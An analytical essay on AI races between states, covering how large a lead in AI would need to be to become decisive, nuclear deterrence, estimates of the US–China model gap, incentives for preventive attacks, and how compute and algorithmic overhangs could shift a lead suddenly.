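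Kokotajlo thinks that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. His examples include the best naval fleets of 1850, which were obsolete by 1860, and the havoc that the Germany of 1939 could have caused in the world of 1910. He reasons that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between 3 and 0.3 years. The lead formula follows the same logic, since the ratio of lead to doubling time stays the same when both shrink by the same factor. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more, even without a sudden takeoff.

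The first weakness of this argument is that the historical examples involve ships and armies that countries had already built. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to make shipbuilding and military training, as well as research, 10 to 100 times faster.

The second is that faster progress also makes it harder to stay a given number of months ahead. Suppose A has 60 secret ideas and B gains ten ideas a month, so B needs six months to catch up. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, B gains 100 ideas a month and catches up in less than three weeks. To keep its six-month lead, A would need 600 secret ideas. It could get them if its laboratories sped up tenfold and kept all their results secret, but not if most new ideas came from research that both countries could read. Kokotajlo later acknowledged that he had confused these two ways of measuring a lead. He still thought that a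 lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage without an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. It accepts that a country could pull away gradually, but argues that this would probably fail because rivals would see the advantage coming and could interfere long before the leader was out of reach, and because the benefits of slow progress would spread across borders.

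Their first reason depends on rivals noticing in time and being able to interfere, and their second on how well the leader keeps secrets. A leader that slowly built a three-year lead in secret would fit Kokotajlo's account better than theirs, but three years is a long time to hide both the research and the resulting weapons.

### Why nuclear weapons may cancel a lead

Even an enormous lead might not let A impose its will on a country that can destroy A's cities. Fearon argues that this is the central fact about nuclear weapons and that AI is unlikely to change it. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to do unlimited harm to the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed country can do that harm even while losing on the battlefield.

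North Korea shows how little other kinds of power matter once a country has this ability. It has about 7% of the United States' population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Fearon thinks its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has failed to stop it from developing them. If AI made A's economy ten times larger, A would have the same problem with B that the United States has with North Korea.

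Fearon says that to escape this situation, A would need either a first strike that destroyed B's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely, for reasons that would apply even to a superintelligent system.

A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose B has 200 such weapons, and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. A would miss two on average, and would destroy all 200 only about 13% of the time. If the chance for each weapon were 99.9%, A would destroy all 200 about 82% of the time. But A couldn't rely on that figure, because one wrong assumption could cause many misses at once.

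A also can't test such an attack. It could run simulations, but these would rest on its own guesses about how B's forces would behave. Fearon contrasts this with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day, so engineers can find out what goes wrong. He doesn't see how A could even estimate its chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together the first time.

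More computing power wouldn't necessarily fix this. B can choose routes and timing at random, and no AI system can predict random choices it has no information about. B can also add decoys. Fearon draws on the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon may be too hard for any computer. Attacks on B's communications might work, but Fearon expects their effects to be temporary, and B can make such attacks harder by isolating its most important systems from outside networks.

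A perfect defence looks harder still. If B launched 500 warheads, a defence that stopped 99% would let five through. B could also overwhelm A's defences with decoys and missiles that change course, or find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Pimpale, who is much more optimistic about missile defence, says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24.

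Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director on the White House National Security Council, reach a similar conclusion in their interview with Rodriguez. They point out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make victory meaningless. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not risk a nuclear war. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders held back during their atomic monopoly partly because they didn't want to start another war or look like aggressors.

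Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that an advantage would last. He accepts that AI might improve A's chances in a first strike if B did not adapt, and that B's efforts to restore its deterrent could start an arms race with its own dangers. Winter-Levy likewise expects periods when B is weak if A advances faster than B adapts, which could happen even with gradual progress if B's bureaucracy was slow to respond.

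### How long a weak period might take to open

Few writers have estimated how long it would take to turn a lead in AI into the ability to disarm a nuclear power. Pimpale estimates two to five years, starting from a sufficient lead. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and doesn't require superintelligence. In it, AI agents do most office work and programming, and they make large systems of satellites and interceptors far cheaper. These systems would include about 100,000 interceptors in space.

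The estimate covers technical feasibility, not whether a government would want to carry out the project. It also assumes very large cost reductions that nobody has demonstrated. So two to five years is a rough guess at how long the project might take if everything worked.

Still, the guess helps to show what a lead would have to achieve. Let *F* be the time A needs to field a system that threatens B's deterrent, and *C* the time B needs to counter it. If B can start its countermeasure only once its own AI matches the AI that A started with, B will be ready after *L* + *C* months. B therefore has a weak period only if:

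*L* > *F* − *C*

If A needs two years, at the short end of Pimpale's range, and B needs one year for its countermeasure, A's lead has to be longer than one year. If the lead is eight months, B finishes its countermeasure after 20 months, four months before A's system is ready. If A needs five years, its lead has to be longer than four years.

B might not have to wait that long to start on a countermeasure, because many of those that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, such as decoys and faster vehicles, need no advanced AI. If B started at the same time as A, it would have a weak period only if its countermeasure took longer to build than A's system.

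Pimpale answers that A could hide its preparations, so B wouldn't know that it needed a countermeasure. A could also respond to each countermeasure with a new one, and its better AI would let it do so faster. But Pimpale also thinks that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation, which is why nuclear deterrence has lasted so long. A would have to be much faster than B, and stay faster for years, to overcome that difference.

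On this evidence, a lead of a few months looks far too short to defeat a nuclear power by building new hardware. A sudden advantage in software is harder to rule out, because *F* might be only weeks. But an attack that nobody can rehearse would still be a gamble, and Fearon's point about temporary effects applies especially to hacking.

This might not reassure B's leaders. They can't test their deterrent against A's AI, just as A can't test its attack, so fear of a disarming strike could still lead them to preventive action, as Karl Mueller warns in the same collection as Fearon.

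### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to more than a year. They differ mostly because they compare different things.

Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

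Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

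| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | Released American and Chinese models up to April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open models and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

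The open–closed gap and the American–Chinese gap are different, though people often treat them as the same because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. A Chinese company could keep a better model closed, and an American company could release an open one. The open–closed gap is more useful for estimating how soon anyone can run a model as good as today's best.

The measured length of a lead also depends on the method. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models would take almost seven months to close, although Epoch measures the same gap as four months. scaling01 explains one reason such figures can disagree in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a follower's model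 rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader's. An analyst can count from the leader's model that scored just above the follower's, the one that scored just below it, or a trend line, and each choice gives a different number of months.

Some measures show almost no gap between the best American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put them 2.7% apart. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' preferences.

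Models separated by small differences of this kind can differ much more on harder work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all its tests, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

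Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. It is popular with users, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks. The cyber result is probably more relevant than users' votes for estimating a military advantage.

All these comparisons cover only released models. If American companies hold a model back for three months before release and Chinese companies for one, an eight-month gap between released models means a ten-month gap between internal ones. If Chinese companies hold models back longer than American companies do, the internal gap is smaller than the gap between released models. Neither government publishes figures that would show which is the case.

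The advantage that a six- or eight-month lead gives depends on how fast AI capability is growing. An eight-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.6 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles once a year, four times if it doubles every four months, and 256 times if it doubles every month.

### How a lead shrinks

A follower can catch up without repeating all of the leader's research, most quickly by stealing a finished model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit in a file, and a country with enough chips could start using them soon after the theft. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher this way and begin its own intelligence explosion. If A's AI doubled in capability every month and B put a stolen model to work three months after A finished training it, B's lag would shrink from eight months to three, and A's advantage would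 fall from 256 times to eight times.

The gap could then widen again if A had more chips or better researchers, so B might have to keep stealing. B might gain more by stealing methods, which it could use to train its own models. Aschenbrenner expects that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms could be equivalent to having a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger. He thinks China could take most of that advantage unless American laboratories improve their security.

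The time the Soviet Union took to build an atomic bomb may be a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would survive theft. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo replies in effect that the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its own bomb. But the Soviet Union had to produce nuclear material before it could use what it had learned, whereas B could use a stolen AI model as soon as it had the chips to run it.

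Imitation is slower and less complete. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at cyber tasks than its general reputation would imply. A developer can copy only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects, and some of the most dangerous ones may not. It also needs access to the better model, so B could not distil A's best systems if A kept them for its own research.

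Publishing a new method or releasing an open model shortens a lead, because every follower can learn from it without breaking a rule. Researchers also often change employers and take what they know with them, which Pimpale thinks is why the leading laboratories have had such similar capabilities. But Pimpale expects this to change if governments start to treat AI research as a national secret. A leader's advantage could then grow quickly even if its research was no faster than before.

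Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" in this way early in the transition. He recalls that Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs got it out anyway. He thinks one AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that leaks won't become 10 or 100 times more frequent just because research speeds up that much. If he is right, each leak would close a smaller part of the gap, because A would have made more progress since the last one.

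Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. A company that withholds its best models loses the income from selling them, which it may need to pay for chips. Katzke and Futerman add that cutting laboratories off from outside networks and watching their staff closely would be expensive and could drive talented people away. Secrecy would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a rival could more easily destroy it in a single attack.

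## How the size of a lead affects the leader and the follower

A's lead may tempt B, the follower, to stop A before A's advantage becomes permanent. It may also tempt A, the leader, to use its advantage while it lasts or to keep B from catching up. Mueller (2025) considers both temptations in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asking how a state would respond if its rival seemed about to reach AGI first, and how a state that already had AGI would respond to a challenge.

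### What each side might do

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four advantages that AGI's advocates think it could give a state: military and cyber power that no rival could withstand, defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. B doesn't have to believe in all four to be afraid. Growth alone would probably give B some years to respond, but a working defence against nuclear attack would remove B's main protection.

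A, by contrast, is already ahead, and B's progress would only take that away. A might attack B's programme to keep its monopoly, or strike first because it expects B to attack. Mueller lists such strikes among the ways a state could protect its AI programme and warns that they could start a major war.

A could also use its advantage for something other than acting against B's programme. Fearon thinks the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize or hold marginal territory, even though it couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A short lead could therefore tempt a leader that wants a limited gain its rival would find hard to reverse.

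Mueller's 2025 paper classifies responses, focusing on preventive action and drawing on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. Mueller sorts preventive attacks by their target (the hardware and its power supply, the AI models, or the people who build and fund them), by how extreme they are, and by how easily the victim could tell who was responsible.

Those last two features limit each other. A state that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. B might be able to delay A by a few weeks quietly, but to delay A by two years it would probably have to do something A could trace.

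### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash try to explain when temptations like these would lead to an attack. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes from the RAND version of their paper. Applied to A and B, the variables look like this:

| Variable | For B, the follower | For A, the leader |
|---|---|---|
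| The expected shift in power | From rough equality to possible subjection | From monopoly back to rough equality |
| How well preventive action would work | Depends on how well A has protected its programme | Perhaps better, if AGI has improved A's weapons or hacking |
| What preventive action would cost | Retaliation from a rival that is getting stronger | Retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival |
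| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Whether A would attack or make extreme demands once it was dominant | Whether B would do so once it had AGI too |

Burdette and Demelash find the danger highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Clark explains that slow adoption lowers the danger because a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

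The framework also helps explain why they consider war unlikely in absolute terms. To risk a war, leaders would have to believe that the shift in power would be decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy them, that force could prevent it, and that they could use force without starting a general war. If each belief independently had a 50% chance of taking hold, the chance of all four doing so would be only about 6%. But the beliefs are probably connected, since leaders who think a rival wants to destroy them may also overestimate its technology. The true figure could then be well above 6%.

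The variables may also partly explain why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one. Before anyone has AGI, B has to act on a forecast that its ministers may not believe. Once A has AGI, A's leaders have seen what it can do and know roughly what B is about to gain. They may also have better means of attack than B had.

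But the first row of the table shows that the follower has the stronger motive, because B could lose its independence while A would lose only its superiority. Van Evera thinks the prospect of mere parity helped to restrain the United States in the early 1950s. The leader still probably has better evidence and means. Burdette and Demelash's finding is easier to accept if A expects something worse than parity when its monopoly ends, or if A thinks a few more months would make its dominance permanent.

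### How speed changes which side is tempted

Suppose A leads B by *L* months, and a lead of *N* months would be decisive. Whether a few more months would matter to A depends on takeoff speed.

- If *L* is smaller than *N*, A doesn't have a decisive lead yet. It could get one by delaying B by *N* − *L* months.
- If *L* is larger than *N*, A's lead is already decisive. B could escape only by delaying A by more than *L* − *N* months.

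Let *L* be eight, CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag, and suppose again that A would need AI 32 times as capable as B's.

| Time for AI capability to double | Decisive lead (*N*) | Delay A would have to cause | Delay B would have to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60 months | 52 months | None |
| 4 months | 20 months | 12 months | None |
| 2 months | 10 months | 2 months | None |
| 1 month | 5 months | None | More than 3 months |

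When progress is slow, an attack would do little for either side, because the leader, A, would have to hold back the follower, B, for more than four years. As progress speeds up, A is the first to be tempted to attack. With a doubling time of two months, A is only two months short of a decisive lead, and a modest act of sabotage might be enough to secure it. With a doubling time of one month, A can wait, and B is the side with a reason to attack.

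Nobody knows *N*, so both sides could be tempted to delay each other at the same time. Suppose capability doubles every two months and A leads by eight months. A's leaders might think they need a ten-month lead, while B's leaders might think six months is enough.

The table also assumes that the lead stays at eight months. If A's lead is growing, B has to act before it reaches *N*. If Fearon is right that no lead in AI can overcome a well-protected nuclear force, *N* is effectively infinite. No lead would then give A a decisive advantage, and B would have no need to attack, whatever the takeoff speed, though its leaders might not realise this.

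A wide lead gives B more to fear but makes A harder to stop. If capability doubles every month and A is two years ahead, B would have to delay A by more than 19 months, and A could use its better AI to protect its laboratories. So B might reasonably give up on stopping A by force.

B might still attempt sabotage. Mueller argues that if an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying. Threats to retaliate in kind may not deter B either. He compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If B's AI programme is far behind, B loses little when A damages it in return. A close follower has more to lose, so the threat should work better when the lead is narrow.

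### The four combinations of speed and lead

The opening table gave only the pressure in each case. These are the reasons for it:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow lead** | B can copy A and hope to overtake it, and A's monopoly ends before A can do much with it | A short delay could decide the contest, so each side has a reason to attack and to fear attack |
| **Wide lead** | B has years to find a remedy, but A has years to turn its lead into military power | B has the most to fear and the least time, and A has little need to attack |

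When the lead is narrow and takeoff is slow, the follower may not mind coming second. Mueller suggests that China might be a "fast follower", content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. An attack would then damage the research that China hoped to copy, so spying would make more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use AGI that a private company had built.

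A's temptation is weak here too. Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years to bring AGI into wide use in their economies and armed forces. If that took three years and A led by eight months, B would have AGI for the last 28 months. The main exception is an advantage that A could use at once, such as a brief superiority in hacking during a territorial dispute.

In the narrow, fast case, either side could win by attacking. Suppose a five-month lead would be decisive and A is one month ahead. A would get a decisive lead by delaying B by four months. B would get one by delaying A by six months, which would make up its one-month deficit and put it five months ahead. Each side can see that the other could win this way, so a preventive motive becomes mixed with a preemptive one. A government that had no plan to attack might attack because it feared that its rival was planning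 to.

An ordinary crisis would also be more dangerous during an AI race. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they think a race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or put pressure on its leaders, even if the war began for reasons unrelated to AI.

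When the lead is wide and takeoff is slow, A's monopoly lasts a long time, so A has no reason to hurry at first. Its temptation to take preventive action grows as the monopoly nears its end. If A reaches AGI two years before B, it may feel secure for 18 months and then start to worry as B gets close. The timing is different for B, which is most exposed once A has used those years to build something that threatens it. B's best chance to prevent this would come before A had finished building.

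When the lead is wide and takeoff is fast, the danger comes mostly from the follower, B. The leader, A, gains little by attacking a rival it is about to leave far behind, and it would risk a nuclear war for an advantage it could get by waiting. B has a much stronger motive to attack, but it would have to delay A for a long time and would have little time to prepare. If B's leaders foresee this, they will prefer to act while A's lead is still small, and they may attack then.

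### Does near-parity make an attack less likely?

The case of a narrow lead and a fast takeoff suggests that a close race is dangerous because a small advantage could settle it. Others could argue that near-parity is reassuring because neither side expects to dominate. On this view, the important factor is the difference in the two sides' capabilities at any given time, and it hardly matters who reaches AGI first if the other side gets there a week later.

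Fearon gives some military reasons to expect parity to be calmer. He guesses that once more than one state has AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers. Better surveillance and targeting make it harder to cross open ground, which an army must do to take territory. And if both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can be sure its own systems will work, so starting an operation becomes riskier. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace". If only one side could break into the other's networks, that could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while.

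The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* comes to a similarly calm conclusion, that AGI would not greatly increase the probability of conflict, provided that it did what its makers wanted. The argument works through several imagined scenarios in which a Hegemon and a Challenger both want AGI and try to increase their relative power. The post says that the form AGI will take is still very uncertain.

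One weakness of near-parity is that the two sides may not agree that they are equal. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals are likely to judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently, and that both could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning. Small errors matter more when the race is close. If A is two months ahead and B's estimate is off by three months, B may think it is in front. With the same error, B would still know it was behind if A led by two years.

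The disagreement about near-parity is mostly about how long first place lasts. Suppose A starts two months ahead of B. If the lead grows by half every six months, because better AI speeds up A's research, A will be about ten months ahead after two years. If the lead instead shrinks by 30% every six months, because B learns from A's work, A will be only about two weeks ahead. People who think a narrow lead is dangerous tend to assume it will grow, while those who find near-parity reassuring tend to assume it will shrink.

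So far, Epoch AI's measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models show neither a lasting breakaway nor a lasting tie. This gives some support to those who think first place is hard to extend. But people were still doing most of the research during most of that period, and the argument for a growing lead is about what happens when AI does most of it. Rendall and colleagues also cite writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, though a follower relying on theft would find it harder to keep up in a fast takeoff.

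Near-parity also can't reassure anyone who expects it to end soon. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Katzke and Futerman make a related argument against racing. A government might race because it cares above all about survival and thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But a rival that thinks the same way has a reason to fight before it loses. A government that expects first place to be permanent should therefore expect its rival to resist. If it expects the lead to be brief, it has less reason to race.

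Shared dangers might make parity easier to accept. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model states' choices. Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others, or systems that don't do what their makers intend. These risks could create conditions for states to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading. Two nearly level states would have good reason to cooperate, because neither could control those risks by slowing down alone.

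Clark sees a difficulty in the finding that belief in powerful AI makes attacks more likely. Officials may be right to warn their leaders about how much AI could change, and most people would think it reckless to keep leaders uninformed. But the warning could convince those leaders that being first is worth a war. If Delaney is right that Chinese beliefs will follow the facts fairly closely, leaders in Beijing would become alarmed mainly when they had reason to be. If beliefs are less reliable, a persuasive briefing or dramatic demonstration could make a government unwilling to accept a six-month gap it had lived with for years.

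## How unused computing power and new methods can shift a window suddenly

The gap between A and B can also change within weeks, without either country building anything. Both already own huge numbers of chips, and a better training method or a decision to use the chips differently could change how much they add to a country's AI capabilities.

A compute overhang is hardware that someone could put to use at once. An algorithmic overhang is an undiscovered method that would let existing hardware do more. Finding such a method can bring a compute overhang into use, since the method might produce a much better model and the chips to run it would already be there. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which, as soon as one powerful AI system exists, there are probably a large number of them.

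Writers use these terms loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, suggests that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. B's leaders would care whether a writer means larger training runs or more copies of a finished model, because A could start running the copies within days but would need months to train a larger model.

### How many copies one cluster could run

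Suppose A trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform) over 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so A's hardware performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Now suppose the model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which is roughly right for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second, or about seven words, needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Dividing A's computing rate by this figure gives about 3.2 million copies. On the day training ends, A could have a workforce the size of a large city's working day and night.

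In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that equals the work of 900,000 copies running at human speed. If a copy generating 10 tokens a second works about as fast as a person, A's training cluster could supply more than three times that much work.

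The calculation leaves out memory. Many copies can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on, and A may run out of memory before computing speed. Chips also tend to work less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, because they spend more time waiting for data. If they ran at a tenth of their training speed, A could run about 320,000 copies. A chip running a copy can't also run an experiment, so A couldn't use its whole cluster for AI researchers and still test their ideas.

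### Four ways a window could move

Suppose A's researchers find a training method that lets each chip do the work of three. A's lead grows once they have trained a model with it. B's chance to stop A starts to shrink, but B may not learn about the method until A releases a model or a scientist talks. If B finds the method first, A's chance to stop B shrinks instead, and A might want to act before B finishes training. The side that makes the discovery can keep it secret, so the other side might get months of warning or none.

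B can watch A build a data centre for a year or more and estimate how many copies of an AI system it could run. But A can switch the chips to research in a few days, so B would get little warning of the change. If the copies then speed up A's research, B's window for preventive action closes sooner than its analysts expected.

A compulsory delay between training a model and using it for research would give B more warning. Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The company also wants Congress to make every leading American laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. For a state that needs five months to respond, such a law would provide up to three of those months, but only if the state knew when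 A had finished training.

While A pauses training and B doesn't, B catches up and has less reason to attack. Near the end of the pause, B's leaders may worry that A has saved up better chips and untried methods, and may see the last weeks as their last chance to attack. A can announce well in advance when it will resume training, but it is much harder for B to check whether A keeps to that date.

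Stealing the weights of A's new model could end B's vulnerability faster than anything B could invent. With a cluster a sixteenth the size of A's, B could run about 200,000 copies of the stolen model. A might then want to act before B used them to train something better, but A might not discover the theft for months. If A released the weights publicly, every country could download them at once and A could never take them back. B would be less exposed, though A could still run 16 times as many copies.

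### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, finds that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher, but broadly consistent with earlier work.

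MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much larger figure, 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. It also measures what matters most to a follower, which is how quickly the computing power needed to match a level someone else has already reached falls.

The difference between these estimates is large enough to change what B should expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Suppose B can spend only a sixteenth of what A spent on training a model. If B's computing power stays the same, the rate of progress determines how long B must wait before it can match that model:

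| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | B's wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 8 months |

The last row is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models. The match could be a coincidence, because Chinese companies also buy more chips and learn from American models' answers. The 60-fold figure is probably too high, since developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and many newer models use more computing power per question.

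All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, B might be able to buy much of what it lacks. ChinaTalk notes that training datasets and practice environments often sell for far less some months after the leading laboratories first buy them.

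### Who gains from a breakthrough

A yearly average can hide jumps, since threefold progress could come from a hundred small improvements or from one large one. The large ones seem to depend on how much hardware the developer has. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed for training at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Multi-query attention, another well-known improvement, did not reduce the computing power needed for training.

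Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that developers who kept moving to larger training runs gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while the gains for small developers were much closer to the pace of hardware progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this kind of dependence on scale and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues side with Gundlach and colleagues, and they illustrate the point with an extreme case:

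*C* = min(*M*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *M* is the quality of the available methods (*A* in the original). The term min(*M*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, so better methods help only a developer with enough compute to use them.

Suppose A has a *T* of 100, B has a *T* of 10, and both have an *M* of 10. A's capability is 10 × 100 = 1,000, and B's is 10 × 10 = 100. Then someone publishes a breakthrough that raises *M* to 100 for everyone. A's capability rises to 10,000, while B's stays at 100. The gap between them grows from 10-fold to 100-fold, even though both have access to the breakthrough.

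But B now has an algorithmic overhang. If it doubles its computing power to 20, its capability rises from 100 to 400, compared with only 200 under the old methods. So a shipment of chips, smuggled or bought, could be worth more to B after a breakthrough than before it. Real methods vary a lot in how much they depend on scale, and this example is an extreme case.

DeepSeek's results are the best-known evidence of how far capabilities can advance when computing power doesn't, and Epoch AI treats its V3 model as a real-world example. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which had slower connections than Nvidia's best chips because of American export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves a great deal of calculation.

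DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with restricted hardware could get close to the frontier, but it did not overtake the leaders. It also published its methods, so laboratories with more chips could use them too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find new methods faster than laboratories with many, because more chips allow more experiments.

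There is also some evidence of a jump at the frontier. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. Over those three years OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. If the leap is real, an outsider following only this measure would have seen almost no change for three years and then a sudden jump.

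### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Some opponents of a pause in AI training argue that it would only build up an overhang of better chips and new ideas, which developers would use all at once when the pause ended. The central question, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts it, is whether a laboratory's progress after a pause resumes at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been without the pause.

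Suppose A is on course to cross B's threshold in 24 months, but after 12 months it stops large training runs for a year. If progress then resumes at the old rate, A crosses the threshold in month 36. If A instead catches up at once, it crosses in month 24, no sooner than it would have without the pause. But B sees a calm year followed by a year's progress in a few weeks, and may have too little warning to respond at all.

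*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post, objects that people who make the argument are often unclear about whether a pause would do net harm or only help less than it seems to. It also takes a recent chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not be followed by a sharp jump, presumably because laboratories that already use every chip they can get have no idle stock to draw on.

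A comment on the same post draws the opposite conclusion. If three new generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end as at the start. This assumes chip makers would invest as much as before while their largest customers were barred from training bigger models. Chip makers might do so, because those customers also need chips to run the models they already sell.

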